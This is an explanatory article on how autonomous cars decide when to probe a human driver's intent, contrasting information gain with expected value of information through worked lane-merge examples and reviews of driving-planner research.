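# Value of information and information gain as criteria for when a robot should probe human intent

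## Learning what a driver will do by acting

Robots that work near people often have to act before they know what those people intend. A standard example is an autonomous car on an entry ramp that needs to merge into the next lane as a human driver draws level with the gap. The driver may slow down and let the car in, or hold speed and close the gap. The car's sensors measure the other vehicle's position and speed well enough, but they can't measure the driver's willingness to yield.

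An autonomous car can watch another driver from a distance, or it can act to find out what the driver will do, such as by edging towards the lane line to see whether the driver slows. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulated car that does this. Edging over takes time and carries some risk, and other drivers may dislike it, so the car's designer needs a rule for when the car should do it. Researchers have used two rules. Information gain values the move by how much uncertainty it removes, while the expected value of information values it by how much it is likely to improve the car's later decisions. The two rules often recommend the same action, but not always.

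### Guessing wrong in either direction

A car that only guesses what another driver will do can take too much risk. In *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), two of the baseline planners overestimated the chance that an approaching car would yield, and the merge ended in a collision.

The opposite mistake is to assume the worst of other drivers. A car that does this waits for a gap that needs nobody's cooperation, and in dense traffic it may wait a very long time. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. *When to Probe and When to Act* (Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, 2026) attributes it to planners that predict where each human driver will go and then treat the prediction as fixed, as if the driver would not react to the car. A milder, related problem has appeared on public roads. In an interview that the radio station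 WUKY (2025) carried, the Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said that Waymo's autonomous cars were deferential at first and always let the other car go when they tied at a four-way stop.

In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) used a simulation to test two mistaken assumptions about other drivers. Their car had to move from the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway to the leftmost within a kilometre. A planner that assumed every driver was average usually succeeded, but it caused many unsafe events, which they defined as hard braking or very slow driving by any vehicle. Another planner treated each driver's temperament as random noise, redrawn at every time step. It could be very safe, but its success rate never exceeded 80%.

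Treating temperament as noise discards useful information. A driver who was impatient two seconds ago is probably still impatient, so the car can learn about the driver's temperament. Sunberg and Kochenderfer class uncertainty about temperament as epistemic, which means learning can reduce it, unlike aleatory uncertainty.

### Hidden state and belief

The hidden state is whatever the robot cannot observe about the person. It might be a goal, a driving style, or whether the person is watching the road or a phone. In the merge, it is the driver's willingness to yield. The simplest version has two values, yield and hold. The robot's belief is its probability distribution over the hidden state, which with two values can be given by a single number p, the probability that the driver yields.

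The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It takes the old probability of each value, multiplies it by how likely that kind of driver was to do what this driver just did, and rescales so that the results sum to one:

new p = p × P(reaction | yield) / [p × P(reaction | yield) + (1 − p) × P(reaction | hold)]

The car updates its belief using only the ratio of two likelihoods, that of a yielding driver doing what the car just saw and that of a holding driver doing the same. If the two are equal, the belief doesn't change, however precise the measurement.

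Passive estimation updates the belief from whatever the person happens to do, without choosing actions in order to learn. Its weakness is that the person's behavior may not reveal their intent. *Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (Qi, Aori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. (MPC is model predictive control, in which the car plans over a short horizon, executes the first step and plans again.) The simulated driver is either cautious or aggressive, and the merging car initially gives each a probability of 0.5. Beyond a set distance from the merging car, both kinds of driver aim for the same cruising speed with the same random variation, so a car that hangs back learns nothing about which kind it faces, even if it watches for a minute. Inside that distance, the cautious driver aims for a speed slightly below the merging car's, and the aggressive driver aims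 for one slightly above it.

So the car has to get close enough to affect what the other driver does. A probe is an action that a robot takes at least partly because the person's reaction will reveal the hidden state. In one run that Qi and colleagues describe, the merging car accelerates briefly at 0.6 seconds, the other driver gives way, the car's belief about the driver quickly settles on "cautious", and the car merges ahead. In the same scene, the planners that could not probe merged behind the other driver.

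Across 600 simulated merges per planner, with half the drivers cautious and half aggressive, a planner that modelled the driver's reactions but did not probe merged ahead 24.6% of the time. The two planners that probed did so 47.3% and 43.0% of the time. None of the three had a collision. Rates in the forties are about what one would expect from a car that merges ahead of nearly every cautious driver and hardly any aggressive one. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of probing, because the planner that did not probe did not learn passively either. It kept weighting both kinds of driver equally in its plans, so some of the gap may come from learning about the driver at all, rather than from probing.

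### A merge with numbers

Suppose that merging ahead pays +10 if the driver yields and −30 if the driver holds, and that merging behind pays 0 either way. The −30 stands for an emergency brake or worse. The expected payoff of merging ahead is

10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30,

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. This is the decision threshold, the belief at which the best task action changes. Below it the car should merge behind, and above it the car should merge ahead. At exactly 0.75 the two are worth the same. The threshold is high because a wrong merge loses three times what a right one earns. In general it equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, so a loss of 90 would put it at 0.9. How much the car knows about the driver has no bearing on it.

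A car that starts at p = 0.5 and has to choose immediately should merge behind, since merging ahead has an expected payoff of −10. But half the time, the driver would have left a gap open for the car to merge ahead.

The car now nudges towards the lane first. A yielding driver slows in response with probability 0.9, and a holding driver slows with probability 0.2, perhaps out of surprise or for an unrelated reason. With a prior of p = 0.5, Bayes' rule gives the following.

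| Reaction to the nudge | Driver yields | Driver holds | Chance of this reaction | New p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slows | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82 |
| Does not slow | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 / 0.45 ≈ 0.11 |

If the driver slows, p rises to 0.82, past the threshold, so the car should merge ahead. Otherwise, p falls to 0.11 and the car should merge behind, as it would have done anyway.

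A failure to slow is stronger evidence than slowing. Slowing multiplies the odds of yielding by 4.5 (0.9 over 0.2), while a failure to slow divides them by 8 (0.8 over 0.1), because few yielding drivers ignore a nudge and a fair number of holding drivers brake. Even after the driver slows, an 18% chance remains that this is a holding driver and that merging ahead will cost 30. Weighted by how often each comes up, the two new beliefs average 0.5, the same as the starting belief. For any probe and any starting belief, the driver's response can move p up or down, but the expected value of p after the probe equals its value before.

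These numbers are based on the assumption that the nudge reveals the driver's disposition without changing it. Sadigh and colleagues make the same assumption and list it as a limitation, since a defensive driver might turn aggressive when a robot starts probing. Probing can also make a driver more cooperative. Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026) follow one merge step by step in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*. After the first probe, their car's belief shifts towards "aggressive". It moves to "neutral" when the driver adjusts speed, and after more probing the driver yields and "cooperative" becomes the most likely label. They describe the probing as both uncovering and influencing the driver's intention. Whether the probing revealed a willingness to yield or created it hardly matters for the merge, but it matters for the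 likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.2, which describe drivers whose dispositions are fixed.

### What an exact solution would do

The standard model for choices of this kind is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. Part of the state is hidden, and the agent gets only observations whose probabilities depend on the state, so it plans over its beliefs about the state. A solution gives, for every possible belief, the action with the highest expected total reward from then on. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, explain why an agent that has computed its belief correctly gains nothing by also remembering its past actions and observations.

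They also stress that a POMDP does not distinguish actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since in general every action does both to some degree. In their example, which resembles the merge, an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a penalty of 100. The agent may also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. With no information, opening a door has an expected reward of −45. After one growl from the left, the agent is 85% sure the tiger is there, but opening the right-hand door would still lose 6.5 on average. When growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two, the agent is 97% sure, and opening the other door gains about 6.7 on average. The best long-run policy is to listen until one side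 has this lead and then open the other door. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the agent should wait for a lead of five.

Listening earns the agent no reward in itself. The agent listens when a plan that begins with listening has a higher expected total reward, after the penalty for listening, than any plan that begins with opening a door. An exact solution would treat the nudge the same way. It would compare "merge behind now" with "nudge, merge ahead if the driver slows, and otherwise merge behind", subtracting the delay and risk of the nudge from the value of the longer plan. The car would probe when the best plan started with a probe, so it would need no separate rule about probing. Sadigh and colleagues write that a robot that could solve the POMDP would trade off optimally between using its current belief and acting to improve it.

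Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete even when the number of steps is finite, so nobody expects an efficient general method. Driving makes the problem harder because positions and speeds are continuous, there are several other vehicles, and the robot must make a new decision every fraction of a second.

Designers therefore approximate, and some popular approximations eliminate probing. *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, by Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, discusses one that chooses each action as if the uncertainty will last for one more step and then vanish. In the merge, such a planner assumes it will know the driver's type after the next step whatever it does, so it has no reason to nudge the driver just to find out. At the next step it is still uncertain and makes the same assumption again.

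How much a planner loses by learning passively depends on the traffic. Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared a passive planner with a fuller approximation of the POMDP that carries uncertainty further into the future. When a single "aggressiveness" parameter fixed all of a driver's traits, the two did about equally well, because the car could infer the rest from a few easily seen habits. When the traits varied independently, the fuller planner did modestly better. They think its advantage was modest because a car could complete the task without giving anything up to gather information. Probing is worth considering only where watching is not enough, and the merge at p = 0.5 is such a case if both kinds of driver behave alike until the car comes near.

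In those situations, a designer who cannot solve the POMDP still has to give the car a basis for deciding when to probe and when to stop. Wang and colleagues, writing in November 2026, complain that earlier information-seeking controllers either rely on explicit cut-offs or keep probing when it is no longer worth much. In the example, a nudge at p = 0.5 reduces the car's uncertainty about the driver on average, and it sometimes turns a merge behind into a merge ahead. The designer has to decide which of these effects should count as a good reason to nudge.

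## Information gain as the reason to probe

A designer who wants to reward the nudge for reducing uncertainty needs a number for how uncertain the car is. The usual choice is entropy. For a belief b that gives probability b(θ) to each value θ of the hidden state, entropy is

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ).

Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural (one bit is about 0.69 nats). With only two kinds of driver, entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when the car is certain either way. It falls slowly at first, to 0.88 bits at p = 0.7, and then faster, to 0.47 bits at p = 0.9.

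Information gain is the expected fall in entropy after a probe. The nudge in the merge starts from p = 0.5, so from 1 bit. If the driver slows, p becomes 0.82 and the entropy 0.68 bits. If the driver doesn't slow, p becomes 0.11 and the entropy 0.50 bits. The chances of these reactions are 0.55 and 0.45, so the expected entropy after the nudge is

0.55 × 0.68 + 0.45 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60 bits,

and the information gain is about 0.40 bits. A perfect probe, one that always exposed the driver's type, would gain the full bit.

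A single reaction can leave the car less sure than before. Suppose the car starts at p = 0.9 and the driver fails to slow. Then p drops to 0.53, and the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to almost 1. The expected gain at p = 0.9 is still positive, at 0.16 bits, because the driver will probably slow and confirm what the car already believed. No probe has a negative expected gain, and if the car is not already certain, the expected gain is zero only when both kinds of driver would react the same way.

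This calculation does not use the payoffs of +10 and −30, so the designer can score a probe without working out how the car will use the answer.

### A planner that maximises information gain

Sadigh and colleagues built their 2016 planner on this quantity. They wrote the interaction down as a POMDP, accepted that they couldn't solve it, and replaced the car's task reward at each step with

H(b_t) − H(b_t+1),

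the fall in entropy from one step to the next. Added up over a planning horizon of N steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave H(b_0) − H(b_N). The car can't change its present entropy, so maximising this sum means finding the steering and acceleration that leave the lowest expected entropy at the end of the horizon.

To do that, the car has to predict how each kind of driver would respond to a plan. The planner assumes the driver chooses the controls that maximise the driver's own reward over the same horizon, as though the driver knew the car's plan in advance. Real drivers don't know the plan, but *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) lists three problems with the alternative of treating car and driver as two players who each reason about the other. The game is intractable, it can have many equilibria with no way to tell which one the person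 has in mind, and people don't make everyday decisions that way.

The driver's reward came from inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a reward function from examples of behavior. Sadigh and colleagues recorded people driving in a simulator and fitted weights for features such as speed, distance from the lane's center and closeness to other cars. The hidden state in their experiments was attention, so they needed one reward for attentive drivers and one for distracted drivers. They made the distracted reward by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions, not by fitting it to recordings of distracted people, so it is a guess about how distraction affects driving.

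Real drivers don't choose the best action exactly, so the belief update needs a model with some noise in it. The planner assumes that an action becomes exponentially less likely as its reward to the driver falls:

P(action | driver type) ∝ exp(reward of the action to that type).

The likelihoods in the merge can be read as the result of how much more or less each driver values slowing than holding speed. A yielding driver slows with probability 0.9 if slowing is worth 2.2 units more to that driver than holding speed, and a holding driver slows with probability 0.2 if it is worth 1.4 units less.

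The planner uses this noisy model to interpret reactions, but when it predicts them, it considers only the single best response for each kind of driver and averages over the kinds. In the merge, this amounts to assuming that yielding drivers always slow and holding drivers never do, while still updating the belief with the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. At p = 0.5 the shortcut hardly changes the gain, which comes out at 0.41 bits instead of 0.40. At p = 0.9 it gives 0.22 bits instead of 0.16, because it ignores the chance that a yielding driver will fail to slow and leave the planner less certain.

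What remains is a search over continuous controls. Sadigh and colleagues used a standard gradient method, which needs to know how the final entropy changes as the car's plan changes. The entropy depends on the plan mainly through the driver's reaction, and that reaction is itself the result of an optimisation. They handled this by noting that the slope of the driver's reward is zero at the driver's best response. Differentiating that condition gives

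change in response per change in plan = −(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂u_H ∂u_R),

where R_H is the driver's reward, u_H the driver's controls and u_R the car's. The mixed derivative measures how far the car's plan alters the driver's incentives. For a driver who puts little weight on collisions it is small, so the predicted response to a nudge is small too. The search moves towards plans that drive the two predicted responses apart. The planner uses MPC, so it repeats the search after every step.

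### Three probes

The three driving scenarios, two on a highway and one at an intersection, each had one autonomous car and one human driver. In all three, the search produced a probe that nobody had programmed.

The autonomous car nudged into another car's lane when the two were side by side on the highway, braked when the other car was behind it in the same lane, and inched forward at the intersection. In the same situations, a passive version that planned only to avoid collisions stayed in its lane, drove straight on, or waited. When the simulated drivers behaved exactly as the planner modeled them, the active car's belief about whether the driver was attentive was more accurate in every case, and the passive car sometimes mistook a distracted driver for an attentive one or the reverse.

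The highway nudge shows how much the choice of hidden state matters. An attentive driver might brake to make room or accelerate to shut the car out, while a distracted driver would carry on at the same speed. Either reaction shows that the driver is attentive, but only braking opens a gap. The car can therefore gain nearly a full bit of information about whether the driver is attentive and still not know whether it can merge.

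### Eight drivers in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues then replaced the simulated drivers with eight people aged 21 to 26, all with a licence and at least two years of driving experience. Each drove a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and encountered both the active and the passive car while attentive and while distracted. For the attentive runs, the researchers told participants to watch the road and avoid collisions. For the distracted runs, participants played a game on a phone while driving.

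On average, the cars assigned a probability of 0.66 to "attentive" when drivers were attentive and 0.34 when they were distracted. These averages pool the active and passive cars, so they show that the cars' belief tracked the drivers' state, but not that probing helped. The evidence for probing comes from comparing the two cars. The active car assigned a higher probability to "attentive" than the passive car did when drivers were attentive, and a lower one when they were distracted. All four combinations of car and driver state differed significantly from each other.

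The significance tests probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. The F statistic for the difference between 0.66 and 0.34 is above 3,000, which is implausibly large for eight people if each person counts as one observation. Time was a covariate, so the analysis seems to have treated the belief at successive moments as separate observations. The direction of the result is believable, since the plots of people's driving show attentive and distracted drivers behaving very differently when the car probes and much more alike when it doesn't. It is hard to say how large the benefit would be with other drivers.

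More importantly for a designer, the study measured the accuracy of the car's belief, not the quality of its driving. It doesn't show that the active car got anywhere sooner or more safely. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that state estimation "is not the end goal" and that balancing it against the task remains a challenge. They claim only to obtain better estimates of the hidden state, not to solve the underlying POMDP any better. They also note that the method needs a reward model for every kind of driver, which may be hard to get and may be wrong, and that they had not tested whether people accept being probed.

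The journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), adds an analysis of how active estimation affects the car's actual reward, and reports that it improved efficiency as well as estimation. It also extends the method from driving style to intentions. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), which covers the same work, gives an example in which a human driver beside the autonomous car may or may not want to move into its lane. If the car estimates passively, it stays level with the driver and its estimate remains uncertain for some time. If it estimates actively, it slows and shifts away to make room, and a driver who wants to merge starts to do so, which reveals the intention. The driver finishes the merge sooner, even though the car's reward includes nothing for helping.

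### Paying for information out of the task

A car that only maximised information gain would be dangerous, so Sadigh and colleagues did not run it that way. Their active car maximised a weighted sum of information gain and task reward, "at the very least" for safety. In the 2016 paper the weight λ multiplies the task reward:

information gain + λ × task reward.

The thesis, the journal version and later papers put it on the other term:

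task reward + λ × information gain.

The two forms rank plans identically, since a weight of λ on the task is equivalent to a weight of 1/λ on information. But a large λ means little probing in the first form and a lot in the second. From here on, λ is the weight on information, meaning the payoff the designer is willing to give up for one bit.

In the merge, suppose that the delay and risk of a nudge reduce the car's payoff by 1 unit. The nudge at p = 0.5 gains 0.40 bits, so the car will nudge if λ is above about 2.5 per bit. With λ = 5 the information bonus is 2 and the car nudges, but with λ = 2 the bonus is 0.8 and it doesn't. The bonus is limited because no plan can remove more entropy than the belief contains. At p = 0.5 the belief contains 1 bit, so a car with λ = 5 will never give up more than 5 units of expected task reward in order to learn.

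The planner needs the bonus because its task term uses only the current estimate of the driver and omits the benefit of choosing better after the driver reacts. The nudge therefore only worsens the task term. The bonus stands in for the omitted benefit, and how well it does so depends on λ. Implicit dual control, another family of planners, counts that benefit directly.

Sadigh and colleagues had no principle for setting λ, so they chose it experimentally, and Sadigh's thesis notes that performance will vary with the value. The task reward also caused problems. In some experiments, it let the car leave the road, oscillate in its lane, or get dangerously close to the human's vehicle and even hit it. Adding a bonus for provoking reactions doesn't correct faults in the task reward, and it gives the car more opportunities to encounter situations where those faults matter.

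Geary, Gouk and Ramamoorthy (2021), in *Active Altruism Learning and Information Sufficiency for Autonomous Driving*, explain why λ is hard to set. If it is too low, the car won't probe, but if it is too high, the car may neglect its objective and choose the most informative action, however dangerous. They also point out that the two terms have different units. Entropy is measured in nats, and its size is unrelated to the size of the rewards, so λ has to convert one into the other as well as express how much the designer cares about learning.

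One of their examples can be checked by hand. The hidden state is the other driver's altruism, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely at first. The car can take a safe action, which has a reward of 2 whatever the driver does. It can nudge the other driver, which has an expected reward of one third and reveals whether altruism is above or below one third. Or it can take a bold action, which has a reward of 3 if altruism is above 7/15 and −5 otherwise, for an expected reward of −0.73. With λ = 1, the information bonus is too small, and the car takes the safe action.

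| Action | Expected reward | Information gain (nats) | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 3 | Total at λ = 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 2.00 | 0 | **2.00** | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Nudge | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.97 | **2.24** | 16.25 |
| Bold | −0.73 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 1.34 | **16.54** |

The car chooses the nudge when λ is between about 2.6 and 20 per nat. Above that range it takes the bold action, which has a 47% chance of losing 5 in reward, because that action divides the possible drivers slightly more evenly. The range depends on the payoffs and the starting belief, so no single λ suits every set of payoffs or every belief. If every reward in the example were ten times larger, the range would start at 26, and a car with λ = 10 would never nudge.

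### Entropy bonuses in 2026

The 2016 planner is now a standard baseline, but its criterion is still in use. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026), a model of how drivers signal to each other during lane changes, maximizes the information that a driver's actions carry about that driver's preferences. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) compares against a version of the 2016 method that rewards both information gain about the person's goal and progress on the most likely goal. It warns that such a robot may over-explore states it is currently uncertain about, even if they are unlikely to reveal the goal. This can happen when the robot's model of the person is inaccurate, because the robot can keep predicting a revealing reaction that doesn't come. It shouldn't happen with an accurate model, since the expected gain is zero wherever every goal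 would produce the same behavior.

A fuller example is the planner in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, from February 2026. Its belief has two levels. The upper level covers the driver's intent, such as yielding or merging aggressively, and the lower level covers the ways of carrying out each intent, such as braking gradually or suddenly. At each step the car looks for the control that minimises

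λ_H × expected entropy of the next belief + distance from target behavior.

The first term is equivalent to the information bonus, since lower expected entropy means higher information gain. (The printed formula puts a minus sign before this term, which would reward uncertainty, but the text describes minimising entropy.) The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of the car's predicted motion is from the designers' preset targets for safe, cooperative driving. A separate constraint limits how bad the worst simulated outcomes can be on average, so the car may not take a serious risk of a crash to gain information.

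The weight λ_H was 0.5, which the paper lists among the settings that performed best across its runs. In this respect, little had changed in ten years. The entropy formula adds up the uncertainty about how the driver would carry out each intent without weighting it by the intent's probability. As a result, a car that is almost certain the driver will yield still earns a bonus for learning how that driver would have merged aggressively.

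The planner did well in simulation, over 500 runs per planner in each of two scenarios.

| Planner | Merges completed safely | Time to merge | Intersections crossed safely | Time to cross |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance steering with probing | 96% | 2.03 s | 94% | 4.14 s |
| Probing with multimodal prediction | 92% | 5.25 s | 88% | 6.80 s |
| Risk-aware planning, no probing | 87% | 4.72 s | 84% | 5.78 s |
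| Information-maximising probing, then influence | 82% | 6.80 s | 78% | 8.02 s |

These results are hard to attribute to the entropy bonus, because the winning planner also differs from the others in its two-level belief, its influence on the driver and its limit on risk, and no run sets λ_H to zero. The planner that most prioritized information gain came last on every measure in the table, behind one that didn't probe at all. The simulated drivers were also deterministic and reacted predictably to probes, which makes a probe more informative than it would be with people. Even so, the winning planner sometimes failed in dense, very fast traffic, where the car had little room to probe and could misjudge an aggressive driver's intent. Some of those runs ended in crashes.

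Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the February planner, changed the bonus in November so that it fades. They replaced entropy with a penalty that depends on the variance of the car's estimate of the driver:

penalty = λ_info × variance / (1 + variance).

The planner averages this penalty over the steps of its horizon. The penalty is close to λ_info when the variance is large and close to zero when the car is nearly sure. In any one plan, the extra task cost the car accepts in order to learn is provably at most the current penalty plus any error in the numerical solver. This is the same kind of bound as the one on the entropy bonus. It falls as the car learns, so the car needs no separate rule for when to stop probing.

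In their simulations, this planner completed 94.6% of merges and 93.2% of intersections, against 86.6% and 84.4% for their own implementation of *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*. The older method collided in about 3% of runs and the new one in just over 1%. The comparison may not be a good test of the older method's probing, though, because it seems to have barely probed. In the merge, it used about a tenth of the new planner's control effort and gained 0.19 nats, compared with 0.58 for the new planner. With a larger λ it might have probed more, which could have improved or worsened its results.

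Wang and colleagues also tested reduced versions of their own planner in 2,880 runs, which comes closer to isolating the effect of probing. A version that sought information but did not adapt its safety margin to its confidence succeeded 88.2% of the time. A version with a fixed margin against risk succeeded 86.7% of the time. It was slower than the first (an average of 7.9 seconds against 6.2) but collided less often (0.5% against 2.1%). The full planner, which probed and also relaxed its margin as it learned, succeeded 92.9% of the time, with 0.9% collisions. Most of the improvement in success came when the car could use what it had learned to drive less cautiously. However, the penalty that makes the car probe is the same for a given variance whether or not the answer could change how the car drives.

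## Expected value of information

A nudge helps the car only if the driver's reaction could change what the car does next. If the car would merge behind whether or not the driver slows, it gains nothing from nudging, however much it learns about the driver. The expected value of information (EVOI) is the average improvement in payoff from choosing after the reaction instead of before it:

EVOI = E_o[max_a E(u | a, o)] − max_a E(u | a).

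Here a is an action such as merging ahead, u is the payoff and o is the driver's reaction. The first term is the expected payoff if the car uses the driver's reaction to update its belief before choosing the best action. E_o averages over the possible reactions, weighted by their probabilities. The second term is the expected payoff of the best action under the car's current belief. Neither term includes any payoff lost by probing.

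In the merge at p = 0.5, the second term is 0, because merging behind pays 0 and merging ahead loses 10 on average. For the first term, the driver slows with probability 0.55, which raises p to 0.82 and the expected payoff of merging ahead to about 2.7. With probability 0.45 the driver doesn't slow, and the car merges behind for 0. The EVOI of the nudge is therefore

0.55 × 2.73 + 0.45 × 0 − 0 ≈ 1.5.

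The car should probe if the EVOI exceeds the cost of the probe, so here it should nudge only if the delay and risk cost less than 1.5. At the cost of 1 assumed earlier, nudging first is worth 0.5 more than merging behind straight away. EVOI and cost are both in units of payoff, so the designer doesn't need a weight λ to compare them. But EVOI, unlike information gain, requires the designer to know what the car will do after each answer and what the outcomes are worth.

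Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, set out this calculation for business decisions, such as whether to accept a batch of purchased parts when the buyer can test a sample first. They called the EVOI of a sample the "expected value of sample information", and that value minus the sample's cost the "expected net gain of sampling". They showed that choosing the experiment with the highest net gain also maximises expected utility, as long as utility is the sum of one part for the experiment and one for the final action. The nudge meets this condition if its cost is the same whichever way the car merges afterwards. If nudging also narrowed the gap, so that merging ahead had a lower payoff, the designer would have to recompute the payoffs instead of just subtracting a cost.

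### The value of a perfect answer

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the EVOI of learning the hidden state θ exactly:

EVPI = E_θ[max_a u(a, θ)] − max_a E(u | a).

At p = 0.5, a car with perfect information about the driver's type would merge ahead of a yielding driver, for a value of 10, and behind a holding driver, for a value of 0, which averages 5. The best choice without that information has an expected value of 0, so the EVPI is 5.

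The nudge is worth 3.5 less than this because the car still makes mistakes after it. In 10% of cases, a holding driver slows and the car loses 30 by merging ahead, which lowers the expected value by 3. In another 5%, a yielding driver fails to slow and the car misses a gain of 10, which lowers the expected value by a further 0.5.

No probe can be worth more than the EVPI, and the EVPI depends only on the payoffs and the current belief. A designer can therefore use it to rule out probes before modelling how people would react to them. At p = 0.05, for example, the EVPI is 0.5, so a probe that lowers the payoff by 1 cannot be worthwhile.

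Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, used the same ceiling in *Information Value Theory* (1966), which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He asked how much a decision-maker should pay a clairvoyant to reveal an unknown quantity. He objected that the measure of information in Shannon's information theory, the source of the entropy formula, depends only on probabilities. If losing all your assets in the stock market is as likely as having whale steak for supper, the theory assigns the same amount of information to both.

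In Howard's example, a company bids for a contract without knowing what the work will cost or what the lowest rival bid will be. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. With no further information, the company should bid 1.25.

| What the company learns before bidding | Expected profit | Value of learning it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 27/96 | 0 |
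| Its own cost | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | 56/96 | 29/96 |

The range of the rival bid is only twice as wide as the range of the cost, so learning it to the same precision removes just one more bit of uncertainty. Yet knowing the rival bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost. Howard explains that a company that knows the rival bid can decide whether to win the contract, because it can bid just below that amount. A company that knows only its own cost can avoid taking work at a loss, but it still doesn't know whether it will win. He concluded that the company shouldn't hire cost accountants unless they charge well under 1/96. Knowing both is worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values, so a designer can't always value each unknown separately and add the results.

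### How the value of the nudge depends on the belief

When p is below 0.75, the car would merge behind if it didn't nudge. It benefits from the nudge if the driver slows and it merges ahead instead. Counting both kinds of driver who might slow, the expected payoff from doing this is

0.9p × 10 − 0.2(1 − p) × 30 = 15p − 6,

which is positive only when p is above 0.4. Below that, p stays under the decision threshold even if the driver slows, so the car merges behind anyway and the EVOI is 0.

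When p is above 0.75, the car would merge ahead if it didn't nudge, and it benefits if the driver fails to slow and it merges behind instead. That avoids an expected loss of

0.8(1 − p) × 30 − 0.1p × 10 = 24 − 25p,

which is positive only when p is below 0.96. Above that, the car is so confident that it would merge ahead even of a driver who ignored the nudge.

| p before the nudge | Best action without a nudge | EVPI | EVOI of the nudge |
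| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | Merge behind | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Merge behind | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Merge behind | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | Merge behind | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.75 | Either | 7.5 | 5.25 |
| 0.9 | Merge ahead | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.96 | Merge ahead | 1.2 | 0 |

With two actions and two kinds of driver, as here, the EVOI of any useful probe is highest at the decision threshold. It rises with p below the threshold because switching to a merge ahead is more likely to help, and falls above it because there are fewer bad merges to prevent. If the nudge carries a penalty of 1, the car should use it only when p is between about 0.47 and 0.92. If the penalty is more than 5.25, the car should never use it.

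Higher stakes don't always make a probe more valuable. If a wrong merge lost 90 instead of 30, the threshold would rise to 0.9. A nudge at p = 0.5 would then be worth nothing, because seeing the driver slow would raise p only to 0.82, which is still below the threshold. The EVPI would still be 5, but the car would need a more revealing probe to gain any of it.

### When the reaction is bad news

At p = 0.9, the car plans to merge ahead, with an expected payoff of 6. If it nudges and the driver doesn't slow, p falls to 0.53 and the best action is to merge behind, with a payoff of 0. The expected payoff has dropped by 6, which may look like a loss caused by the nudge.

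But the 6 was estimated from a belief that the car no longer holds. With p at 0.53, keeping to the old plan has an expected payoff of about −8.8. Merging behind is 8.8 better, so observing this reaction is worth 8.8. The reaction has a 17% chance of occurring, so it contributes 8.8 × 0.17 ≈ 1.5 to the EVOI. If the driver slows, the car's expected payoff rises from 6 to 9, but observing this reaction is worth nothing because the car was going to merge ahead anyway.

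Raiffa and Schlaifer defined the value of a single result as the expected utility of the new action minus that of the old one, using the updated belief for both. Averaging the change in expected payoff over all results gives the same total. In the example, the car's expected payoff has an 83% chance of rising by about 3 and a 17% chance of falling by 6, which again comes to 1.5. The two methods differ on individual results, though. A designer who scored logged probes by the change in expected payoff would credit the ones that merely confirmed the plan and penalise the ones that prevented a bad merge.

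### Why free information has no negative expected value

The EVOI in the table is never below zero, and this is true of every probe, whatever the payoffs. Let a* be the best action under the current belief. After any reaction o, the car can still take a*, so its best action then is at least as good:

max_a E(u | a, o) ≥ E(u | a*, o).

If we average both sides over the possible reactions, the left side becomes the first term of the EVOI formula. The right side becomes E(u | a*), because the updated beliefs average out to the current one. Since a* is the best action now, E(u | a*) is the second term, so the difference between the two terms can't be negative. It is zero only if one action would be best after every possible reaction.

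The same argument shows why the EVPI is an upper bound on the value of seeing a reaction. A car that has already seen the reaction can't do worse on average by also learning the driver's type, and once it knows the type, the reaction adds no information about the payoffs.

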